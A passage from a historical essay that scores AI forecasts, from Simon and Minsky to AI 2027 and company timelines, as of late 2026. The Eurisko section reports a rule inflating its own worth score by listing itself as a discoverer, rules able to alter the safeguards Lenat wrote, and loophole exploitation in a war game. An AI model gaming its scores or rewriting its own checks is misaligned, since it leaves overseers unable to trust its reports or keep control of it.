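When the theorem prediction came true depends on what "important" and "discover" mean. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. The AI proofs of autumn 2026 are important by any standard. But people had posed most of these problems, so someone who thinks discovering a theorem includes coming up with the statement could still hesitate to say that AI discovered them.

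The prediction about music doesn't specify how many critics have to approve. The second half of the prediction about psychology, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in full, is loose because it also allows theories to take the form of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". A psychologist who describes memory as storage and retrieval might meet that condition without ever writing a program. Even so, the claim that "most theories" would take one of these forms was too strong.

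The mathematician Richard Bellman (1958) mocked the predictions in *Letter to the Editor*, published in the same journal. He advised anyone who hoped to be honored as a prophet, "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell (1958), in their own *Letter to the Editor*, took him to mean that their forecasts were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge. Because the forecasts had a deadline, it was possible to show that they were wrong.

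### Deadlines for human-level machines

Simon made a broader prediction in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He meant technical capability, and he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough, irregular surroundings. No machine had come close by 1985. Commercial AI at the time consisted largely of expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists in one narrow field.

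Good was more cautious about his ultraintelligent machine, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He finished the first draft in April 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, so his prediction allowed almost 38 years, but nobody built such a machine in that time.

The most extreme prediction of the period is also the least reliably documented. On November 20, 1970, Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot in California. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, and would then educate itself, reach the level of a genius in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. If the quotation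 is accurate, Minsky was predicting an intelligence explosion by about 1979.

Minsky said that Darrach had misquoted him, according to Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*. The article is the only source for the wording. Darrach also reported that other researchers found the timetable wishful and that many asked for 15 years instead, which was still far too short. Minsky's optimism is undisputed in his 1967 textbook *Computation*, where he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation". That phrase sets no exact deadline, but a generation had passed by 2000.

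### Dreyfus and the limits of digital computers

Skeptics began collecting failed predictions well before these deadlines passed. The RAND Corporation, a research organization where Newell and Simon had worked on their programs, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the research. According to Brey (2001), he got the job through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) described a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Newell and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years without getting a system that translated well. One reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the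 proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

The geometry program also led to a failed forecast. In 1960 its inventor, Herbert Gelernter, recalled that three years earlier most people had thought such a program would not exist by then. He wrote that hardly any expert would now deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in 1963.

Dreyfus also had a theory of why progress had slowed. Applied to chess, it runs:

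1. A program chooses a move by working through possible continuations.
2. The number of continuations grows exponentially, and every known heuristic for reducing it either discards some good moves or leaves too many to examine.
3. People avoid this problem because they first notice that one part of the board looks promising, and only then calculate.
4. This noticing depends on a vague awareness of the whole position. A digital computer can't have that, because it processes only separate, unambiguous facts.
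5. So digital computers will never play chess much better than they do now.

He made similar arguments about grasping which features of a problem are essential and about tolerating ambiguity, which people do whenever they use language. He expected computers to succeed at tasks with complete and simple rules, such as tic-tac-toe, and recommended that people work with them on the rest. He thought intelligent machines would need a completely different kind of computer, of which the human brain was the only known example, but he did not claim that such machines were impossible.

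The argument depends most on step 4, but being unable to imagine how a program would do what a chess player does doesn't show that no program can do it. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, made this objection at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which appeared after Dreyfus had lost to a chess program. Papert also complained that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the 1950s, without asking what one with a million times the capacity could do. He wrote that knowing a limit exists doesn't help researchers who don't know where it is.

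### The Lighthill report

In Britain, criticism of this kind directly affected funding. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the head of the Science Research Council, which paid for most British university research, asked the hydrodynamicist Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. Researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer at the time. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding with people in the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments by specialists.

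Lighthill found respectable work in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He thought such models had improved psychology by showing which theories could not be made to work. But he was not convinced that research on general-purpose robots connected the two areas, as it was supposed to. He reported that most AI researchers were disappointed with the results of the previous 25 years.

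He blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. For example, if each chess position allows 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means examining about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times as fast can search only about two moves further in the same time, so faster machines alone seemed unlikely to solve the problem.

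Heuristics reduced the combinatorial explosion, but Lighthill noticed that they worked only when programmers had supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the problem. DENDRAL, one of the best programs of the time, inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements by applying what chemists already knew. Lighthill considered this dependence a serious setback for hopes of general machine intelligence. Some scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He suggested comparing such claims with how earlier predictions had turned out.

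The report led to a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. In 1966, a review of machine translation by the US National Academy of Sciences had a similar effect, and American agencies then withdrew most of their support for that research.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

British funders returned to AI in the early 1980s, partly because of Japan. At a Tokyo conference in 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. The ten-year project began in 1982. Its designers chose to express the knowledge as logical statements and to build computers with many processors that could draw inferences from those statements in parallel.

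The plans alarmed other governments. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's developers, warned in a 1983 book written with McCorduck that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Britain started the Alvey Programme, which included research on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and the United States and the European Community also began large programs.

By 1992 the Japanese project had cost about $400 million. Andrew Pollack reported in The New York Times that June that it was ending without having met its most ambitious goals and that the ministry would offer its software free to anyone. The project was a partial success as research on parallel computing, because it had built working parallel computers and the logic-based software to run on them. But its machines could not converse or understand pictures as the plans had described, and companies had little use for specialized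 hardware when ordinary computers were improving so quickly.

### Eurisko, a program that changed its own rules

None of these efforts required a machine to improve itself, but Douglas Lenat of Stanford University tried to build one that could. His 1976 program AM explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to definitions and checking whether the results were interesting. It rediscovered arithmetic and then stopped producing good ideas. Lenat concluded that AM needed new heuristics for each new subject, so he began work on Eurisko, which would look for heuristics as well as mathematical concepts. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how the program worked.

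Eurisko stored a heuristic in the same format as any other concept, with separate entries for its conditions, its actions and its worth. This meant that one heuristic could modify another. Lenat gives the example of a rule called H12:

1. H12 had often succeeded. Another rule recommended generalizing anything that often succeeds, so Eurisko added this task to its list.
2. H12 applied only when several conditions were all true. Eurisko made a version that applied when any one of them was true, by replacing AND with OR.
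3. The new version passed its preliminary test much more often, but it turned out to be relevant no more often than H12. Eurisko deleted it.
4. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.
5. The new rules took effect only some of the time while Eurisko kept statistics on them. The rule about AND and OR became permanent.

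This was a small but genuine case of a program getting better at improving itself.

Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under rules that filled more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, so there were about 10⁵⁰ possible ships. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into design rules.

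Eurisko started with about 20 large, powerful ships, much like the fleets that most human players chose. It ended with 96, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 50 ships and destroyed the entire enemy fleet. It won the national tournament in 1981, although Lenat had never played the game. The organizers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and had no armor.

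Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the 100 left after the first hit could run the ship as before. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to a real navy. The simulator made fleet design a verifiable task, and Eurisko found any designs that scored well in it.

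Lenat also helped a great deal. After about every 12 hours of computing, he removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked, which means he intervened roughly a hundred times over 1,300 hours. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko's self-improvement didn't keep going. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. But none of these was a powerful new heuristic specific to mathematics. Eurisko could also rewrite the code that controlled its own operation, but Lenat reported that this had "always resulted in bugs".

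Some rules gained high scores without being useful. A heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Another new rule recommended deleting every rule that Eurisko had invented, and was itself among the first deleted. Because the rules could alter any safeguard Lenat wrote, he eventually had to put some of the code where they could not change it.

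Lenat came to think the main problem was how the programs represented knowledge. AM's definitions started as a few lines of Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew to half a page, and most changes to them produced nonsense. The heuristics were even longer. Lenat spent years dividing them into labeled pieces, and reduced the average piece from 60 lines of code to three. Changes to heuristics started to produce useful new ones only after that. Eurisko needed about one new type of label for every seven heuristics it found.

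Lenat and Brown extended this explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They argued that if a random change to a Lisp definition often yields good mathematics, some of the credit for the programs' discoveries belongs to the people who designed Lisp. On this account, each improvement made the next one harder to find unless someone also improved the notation. Eurisko could sometimes improve the notation itself, for example by dividing an overlong list of circuit parts into several types, but Lenat had done much of this work.

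The explanation is plausible but largely untested. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out why it succeeded and failed. Lenat had already changed his mind once, having first blamed AM's limits on a lack of heuristics. He later decided that programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. Haase, who built a successor to Eurisko, observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

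### What the failures had in common

In most of these cases, researchers solved the easy part of a problem and assumed that the rest would take similar effort. Dreyfus quotes Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, as saying that the problems solved in its first year were many but "just the simplest ones". Suppose researchers solve 90 of a project's 100 problems in a year, but each of the other ten takes 100 times as much work. They have then done only about 8 percent of the total work.

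The programs also depended on people to decide what mattered in each new subject. Programmers chose the features for recognizing letters, chemists supplied DENDRAL's knowledge, and Lenat designed most of Eurisko's labels. Success in one field was therefore weak evidence of how quickly a program would succeed in another.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe an early split between researchers who wrote programs to manipulate symbols and others who simulated networks of neurons that could learn. Most of the work in this section belongs to the first tradition, and current language models belong to the second. The biggest difference is that current models learn from data which features of text or images are useful, so nobody has to list them in advance. A single model can also write programs, translate and prove theorems. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks already outperformed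 people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation. The exception was problem solving, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that exception much harder to defend.

Simon and Newell extrapolated from a handful of programs. Forecasters in 2026 have better evidence, because they can use years of measurements on hundreds of tasks. But the remaining tasks may still be the hardest, especially if researchers mostly measure what is easy to score.

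AI has overcome the obstacle that stopped Eurisko from rewriting its own code. Lenat found that almost any random change to a large program broke it, but Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic, and much of it works. It is less certain whether AI can find out why an approach has stopped working and change it, as Lenat did when AM stopped producing new ideas. The agents in the shadow evaluation of 2026 were poor at this.

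## Dated forecasts of superintelligence since 1993

The next people to predict when superintelligence would arrive mostly worked outside AI laboratories, and they based their forecasts on the price of computing rather than the success of particular programs. Since about 2021, forecasters have been able to extrapolate from a record of steadily improving AI systems. Their forecasts are more detailed, and some of the deadlines have already passed.

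### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, spoke at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for the previous thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

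Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected computers to match the raw power of the brain first, and the software to follow after some false starts. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware that powerful was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally assumed, in which case the computers of the time might be too weak by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex design work. Processor clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, but chips kept improving by doing more operations at once.

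Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023. In Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, the page *Vernor Vinge* lists the forecast as closed and incorrect. The page omits his outer bound of 2030, which he still considered reasonable in 2003. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) presented the singularity as one of several scenarios. In another, hardware and software stop changing much.

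Even the 2023 date is hard to score. Vinge predicted the "means to create" superhuman intelligence, and someone who thinks today's methods need only more computing power could say those means existed by then. He also allowed for other routes, including computer interfaces so intimate that their users could reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, so a lenient judge might say this route had succeeded before he gave the talk.

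### Kurzweil's two dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that a machine would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He repeated both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He argued that computing power per dollar had grown exponentially since long before the microchip, through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, as the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* explains. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he got from this trend to 2045 roughly as follows:

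1. A computer can do the work of a human brain with 10¹⁶ calculations a second.
2. Ten billion brains therefore amount to 10²⁶ calculations a second.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy that much computing power.
4. The world will then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000.
5. So each year people will create a billion times as much intelligence as all of humanity had in 2005.

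The last step is the weakest, because it equates computing power with intelligence. Step 3 also looks unlikely. In 2026, $1,000 buys roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. For that figure to reach 10²⁶ by 2045, it would have to double about every six months, much faster than it has been doubling.

Kurzweil's test for 2029 was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by then. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer has to fool at least two judges. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute chats. That result would satisfy many descriptions of the Turing test but not the terms of the bet.

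### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996, when he was a teenager. The essay makes the argument that Chalmers later called a speed explosion. Yudkowsky used the trend in computing speed and an estimate of the brain's processing power to estimate that the Singularity would come in 2021, and added that he would like to bring it about sooner. Around 2001, his new organization, the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), guessed that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

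Those forecasts failed, since the institute never built such an AI and nobody else had done so by 2021. Yudkowsky has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He was disavowing much more than the dates, since he had also believed that a superintelligence would naturally be good. In 2021 he criticized the practice of forecasting when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains, which was the method he had used to choose 2021.

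His candid disavowal doesn't remove the forecasts from the record, but it makes them weak evidence about his later arguments, which rest on different reasoning and mostly don't include dates.

### Hanson's objections in 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought that one small team's AI might improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world in weeks or less. Hanson had four main objections:

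1. Economic growth has sped up enormously twice before, with farming and with industry, and neither time did one village or company leave everyone else behind.
2. Progress consists of many small improvements that competitors copy and trade, so nobody stays far ahead for long.
3. Intelligence depends more on a large stock of knowledge than on one brilliant design. Hanson took this to be the lesson of Lenat's move from Eurisko to Cyc.
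4. Yudkowsky's central concepts, such as recursive improvement, were new abstractions that nobody had tested on past events.

Hanson did expect rapid change. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. He expected computer simulations of individual human brains to cause this jump and the gains to spread widely.

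Neither man gave a date, but each now looks right on different points. The leading AI companies have thousands of employees, enormous data centers and close competitors, much as Hanson would have expected. But they built their systems with general learning methods, not with hand-written knowledge like Cyc's or simulated brains.

Close competition matters less if AI self-improvement speeds up research. If AI makes research 25 times as fast, a two-month lead equals about four years of progress at the old speed. Hanson's second objection therefore depends on competitors copying improvements quickly enough to keep up.

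### Kokotajlo's history of the future

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that predicted year by year how AI would develop up to 2026. OpenAI hired him a year later. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit.

The post predicted models that reason step by step in words, giving models more computing power while they answer, and training runs costing $100 million. It also predicted broad American controls on chip exports, though it put them in 2024 and they came in 2022. AI propaganda has been less effective than the post predicted. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten called the result "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", but he helped write the post's sequel, so his praise is not independent. Williams (2026), who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, agrees in *The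 Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the post has held up surprisingly well.

Kokotajlo's story stopped in 2026, before any intelligence explosion. Its success shows that he could foresee several years of ordinary AI progress, which is much easier than predicting when an intelligence explosion will begin.

### How *AI 2027* reaches superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that progress in the scenario doesn't depend on new chip factories because cleverer researchers can get more out of the chips they have.

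The dates come from a companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). *Takeoff Forecast* first estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or additional computing power, then how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Forecast, assuming the first date | Speed of software progress compared with people alone | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
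|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coder, but is faster and cheap to copy | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 times | 4 |
| The same for the best AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 |
| AI is vastly better than the best AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 |
| AI is vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

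Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that coding would become about 100 times as fast, but the first multiplier is only 5 because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide which to run.

Work that would take humans four years would take almost ten months at 5 times the speed and two months at 25 times. The speed rises during this step, and the forecasters gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. The median time for the step in their simulation was therefore about four months. In the whole story, research that would take humans 118 years is done in less than one year.

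Most of these numbers are informed guesses, and the forecasters later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment. Their 80 percent range for how long humans alone would take to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Almost any outcome would fit a range that wide, but the dates in the story can turn out wrong.

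The authors later explained that the story's dates reflected the year they considered most likely, 2027, and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 10 percent chance of happening in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the event won't have happened by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

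### The authors' revisions

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could fully automate coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original timeline, had originally forecast 2032. One reason for the later dates was a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which assumed that AI would help less before coding was fully automated. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the year originally given as most likely with the new medians.

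The dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median returned to mid-2028 in April 2026 and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The task length measured by METR was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and coding agents had impressed both forecasters. FutureSearch's forecast moved by only a year, to 2031.

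The largest revision followed METR's November assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They had calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given an under 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

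They predicted the new date in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave the summer or early autumn of 2027, while extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their own model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and later dates when they also required a smaller effect in May. These results agree fairly well, but several rely on the same few facts about one company. The model's forecasts are also doubtful because it had given what happened a probability of less than 4 percent, and they could not determine what had gone wrong with it. If the true acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, what happened was much less surprising and there was much less reason to revise the forecast.

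Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, thought people were revising their forecasts too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argued that faster AI research at Anthropic is not evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research. He also thought growth in the computing power available for experiments had probably caused some of the acceleration.

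### Grading *AI 2027* so far

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story's numbers with reality and found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. For example, the story predicted that AI would score 85 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

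The overall grade depends heavily on how the grader combines the numbers. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 percent, and the median prediction was at 84 percent. The authors thought both figures gave too much weight to predictions about computing power. The grade for task length is even less certain, because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve showed, but 1.04 times as fast as the authors' model implied.

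Others reached different verdicts. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and about a month late. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that actual progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, but counted the section on China as a miss. In the story, the Chinese government concentrates its AI companies' resources in one national project by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this.

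In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the story. The story has AI making software progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Their estimate for Anthropic was 1.7, but that figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from adding chips. If half of progress normally comes from software and AI speeds up only that half, software progress has to be 2.4 times as fast to produce an overall figure of 1.7. That would put Anthropic ahead of schedule, provided that METR's rough estimate of AI's share is right.

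Some published comparisons of forecasts with events are too loose to count. FutureSearch matched the Pentagon's February 2026 decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk to a passage in *AI 2027* about people sympathetic to AI safety losing their positions inside the laboratory. Both involve politics and AI safety, but *AI 2027* did not predict that a government would blacklist an AI company. FutureSearch's match on hacking was much better. *AI 2027* predicted that training a model to write code would also make it a good hacker, and Anthropic reported this about Mythos Preview.

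### Two forecasts from Anthropic

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, by March 2026.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the world's, the first forecast clearly failed, since Google and Microsoft put AI's share of their own code at around a third or less in spring 2025. In October 2025 he said that the 90 percent figure had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But the first company-wide figure above 90 percent that Anthropic published was for September 2026, so by that measure the forecast was a year late even at the company best placed to fulfill it. Many programmers laughed at the forecast in 2025, but it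 was right about the direction of change, and those who expected little to happen were wrong.

The same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction at all, but said the prediction should be more precise and was unlikely to come true. The deadline is now months away. The mathematical proofs of 2026 meet the standard in one discipline, but AI has not shown the same ability in most others.

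### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals. OpenAI would have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026, and by March 2028 it would have a "legitimate AI researcher" that was fully automated (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). He added that OpenAI might completely fail.

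On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared the first goal met. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set and defined the goal, then measured and graded its own performance. The definition was also lenient, since the system only had to complete well-defined tasks under human direction.

OpenAI published evidence that its agents succeeded more often in July than in January at tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI's definition mentions tasks of a few days. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. The system could still be called an intern, because human interns also need help and rarely plan the research. OpenAI met the goal by its own definition, but outsiders can't check how reliably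 the system handles the longest tasks.

The 2028 goal could cause a similar argument. Bellan's report called the future researcher "fully automated", while OpenAI now describes one that works under human supervision. A system that still needs a person to approve its larger decisions would fit OpenAI's current description but might not count as fully automated.

### Which forecasts can be scored

| Forecast | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
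|---|---|---|
| Vinge: means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the latest | Failed for 2023 on the usual reading; outer bound not yet due |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil: singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky and his institute: AI beyond human level | 2008–2010, 2020 and 2021 | Failed |
| Kokotajlo: developments up to 2026 | 2026 | Partly met, with many successes |
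| *AI 2027*: developments in 2025 and 2026 | 2026 | Partly met, mostly late |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence | December 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei: 90 percent of code, then nearly all | September 2025 and March 2026 | Failed for the industry; Anthropic reached 90 percent late |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI: research intern | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measurements |
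| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one is useful even if it is improbable, because people can examine it. *AI 2027* contains both kinds. Its entry for late 2026, which Bmann Consulting's *AI 2027* reproduces, includes a 30 percent rise in the stock market during the year and a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington. Readers can check both figures in January 2027. The entry also describes the job market for junior software engineers as "in turmoil", and graders could disagree about whether that came true.

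Forecasts worded with "could" or "potential" are also hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. If no takeover happens, the warning may still have been reasonable, because a real danger does not always come about. Judging whether Christiano tends to exaggerate would require a stated probability for this forecast and a comparison with many of his others.

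A forecast also cannot be proven wrong if its conditions are not met. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes sense for a group campaigning for a slowdown, because a successful campaign would otherwise count against its forecasts. But if AI companies slow down in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether a superhuman AI researcher would have arrived on time.

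## What the record of failed predictions shows

Critics often turn this history into an argument against the forecasts of 2026:

1. For seventy years, people have predicted that machines would soon match or surpass human intelligence.
2. Every such prediction whose deadline has passed was wrong.
3. The forecasts of 2026 are more of the same.
4. So they are probably wrong too.

Premise 2 is true on any ordinary reading, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because until such a machine exists, every expired prediction of it has to be wrong, whether the machine is one year away or a thousand. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), the catalog on the Boys Who Cried AI site, sorts its entries into "Closed (falsified)" and "Open", with no category for predictions that came true. The argument therefore depends on premise 3, and on whether the reasons for the earlier failures still apply.

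### Ninety-five predictions with dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of the record. It draws on 257 predictions about AI that researchers at MIRI had collected, 95 of which gave some kind of date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint when a prediction gave a range, and the median member's estimate when it came from a group of experts. If someone had predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

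The experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. The most common forecast was that AI was about two decades away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The joke seems to be unfair, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

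Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not visibly helped. They explained that experts tend to be good at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets hardly any feedback.

This is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it applies to late dates as much as early ones. The resemblance to failed predictions also proves little, because the study compared only how far ahead people were looking. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, someone who said in 2010 that it was twenty years away will have been right, even though Simon made a similar prediction in the 1960s and was wrong. Most of the study's 95 predictions had not yet come due in 2012.

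The forecasts of 2026 don't fit the old pattern very well. Someone who makes a forecast twenty years out is unlikely to be embarrassed by it during their career, but Jack Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 can be checked in about two years. The usual explanation for bad AI forecasts, that nobody has to face the result, is therefore weaker in his case, though the short deadline doesn't make his forecast more likely to be true.

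Armstrong and Sotala also drew a still useful distinction between "grind", which is progress from hard work and money, and insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind and bad at predicting insight. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, and they took its age as a hint that it probably wasn't about to be solved. Fourteen years after they wrote this, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. Patel and Klainerman disagree partly about which kind of progress AI research needs. If Patel is right that it needs mostly grind, its progress should be easier to forecast than the old record suggests.

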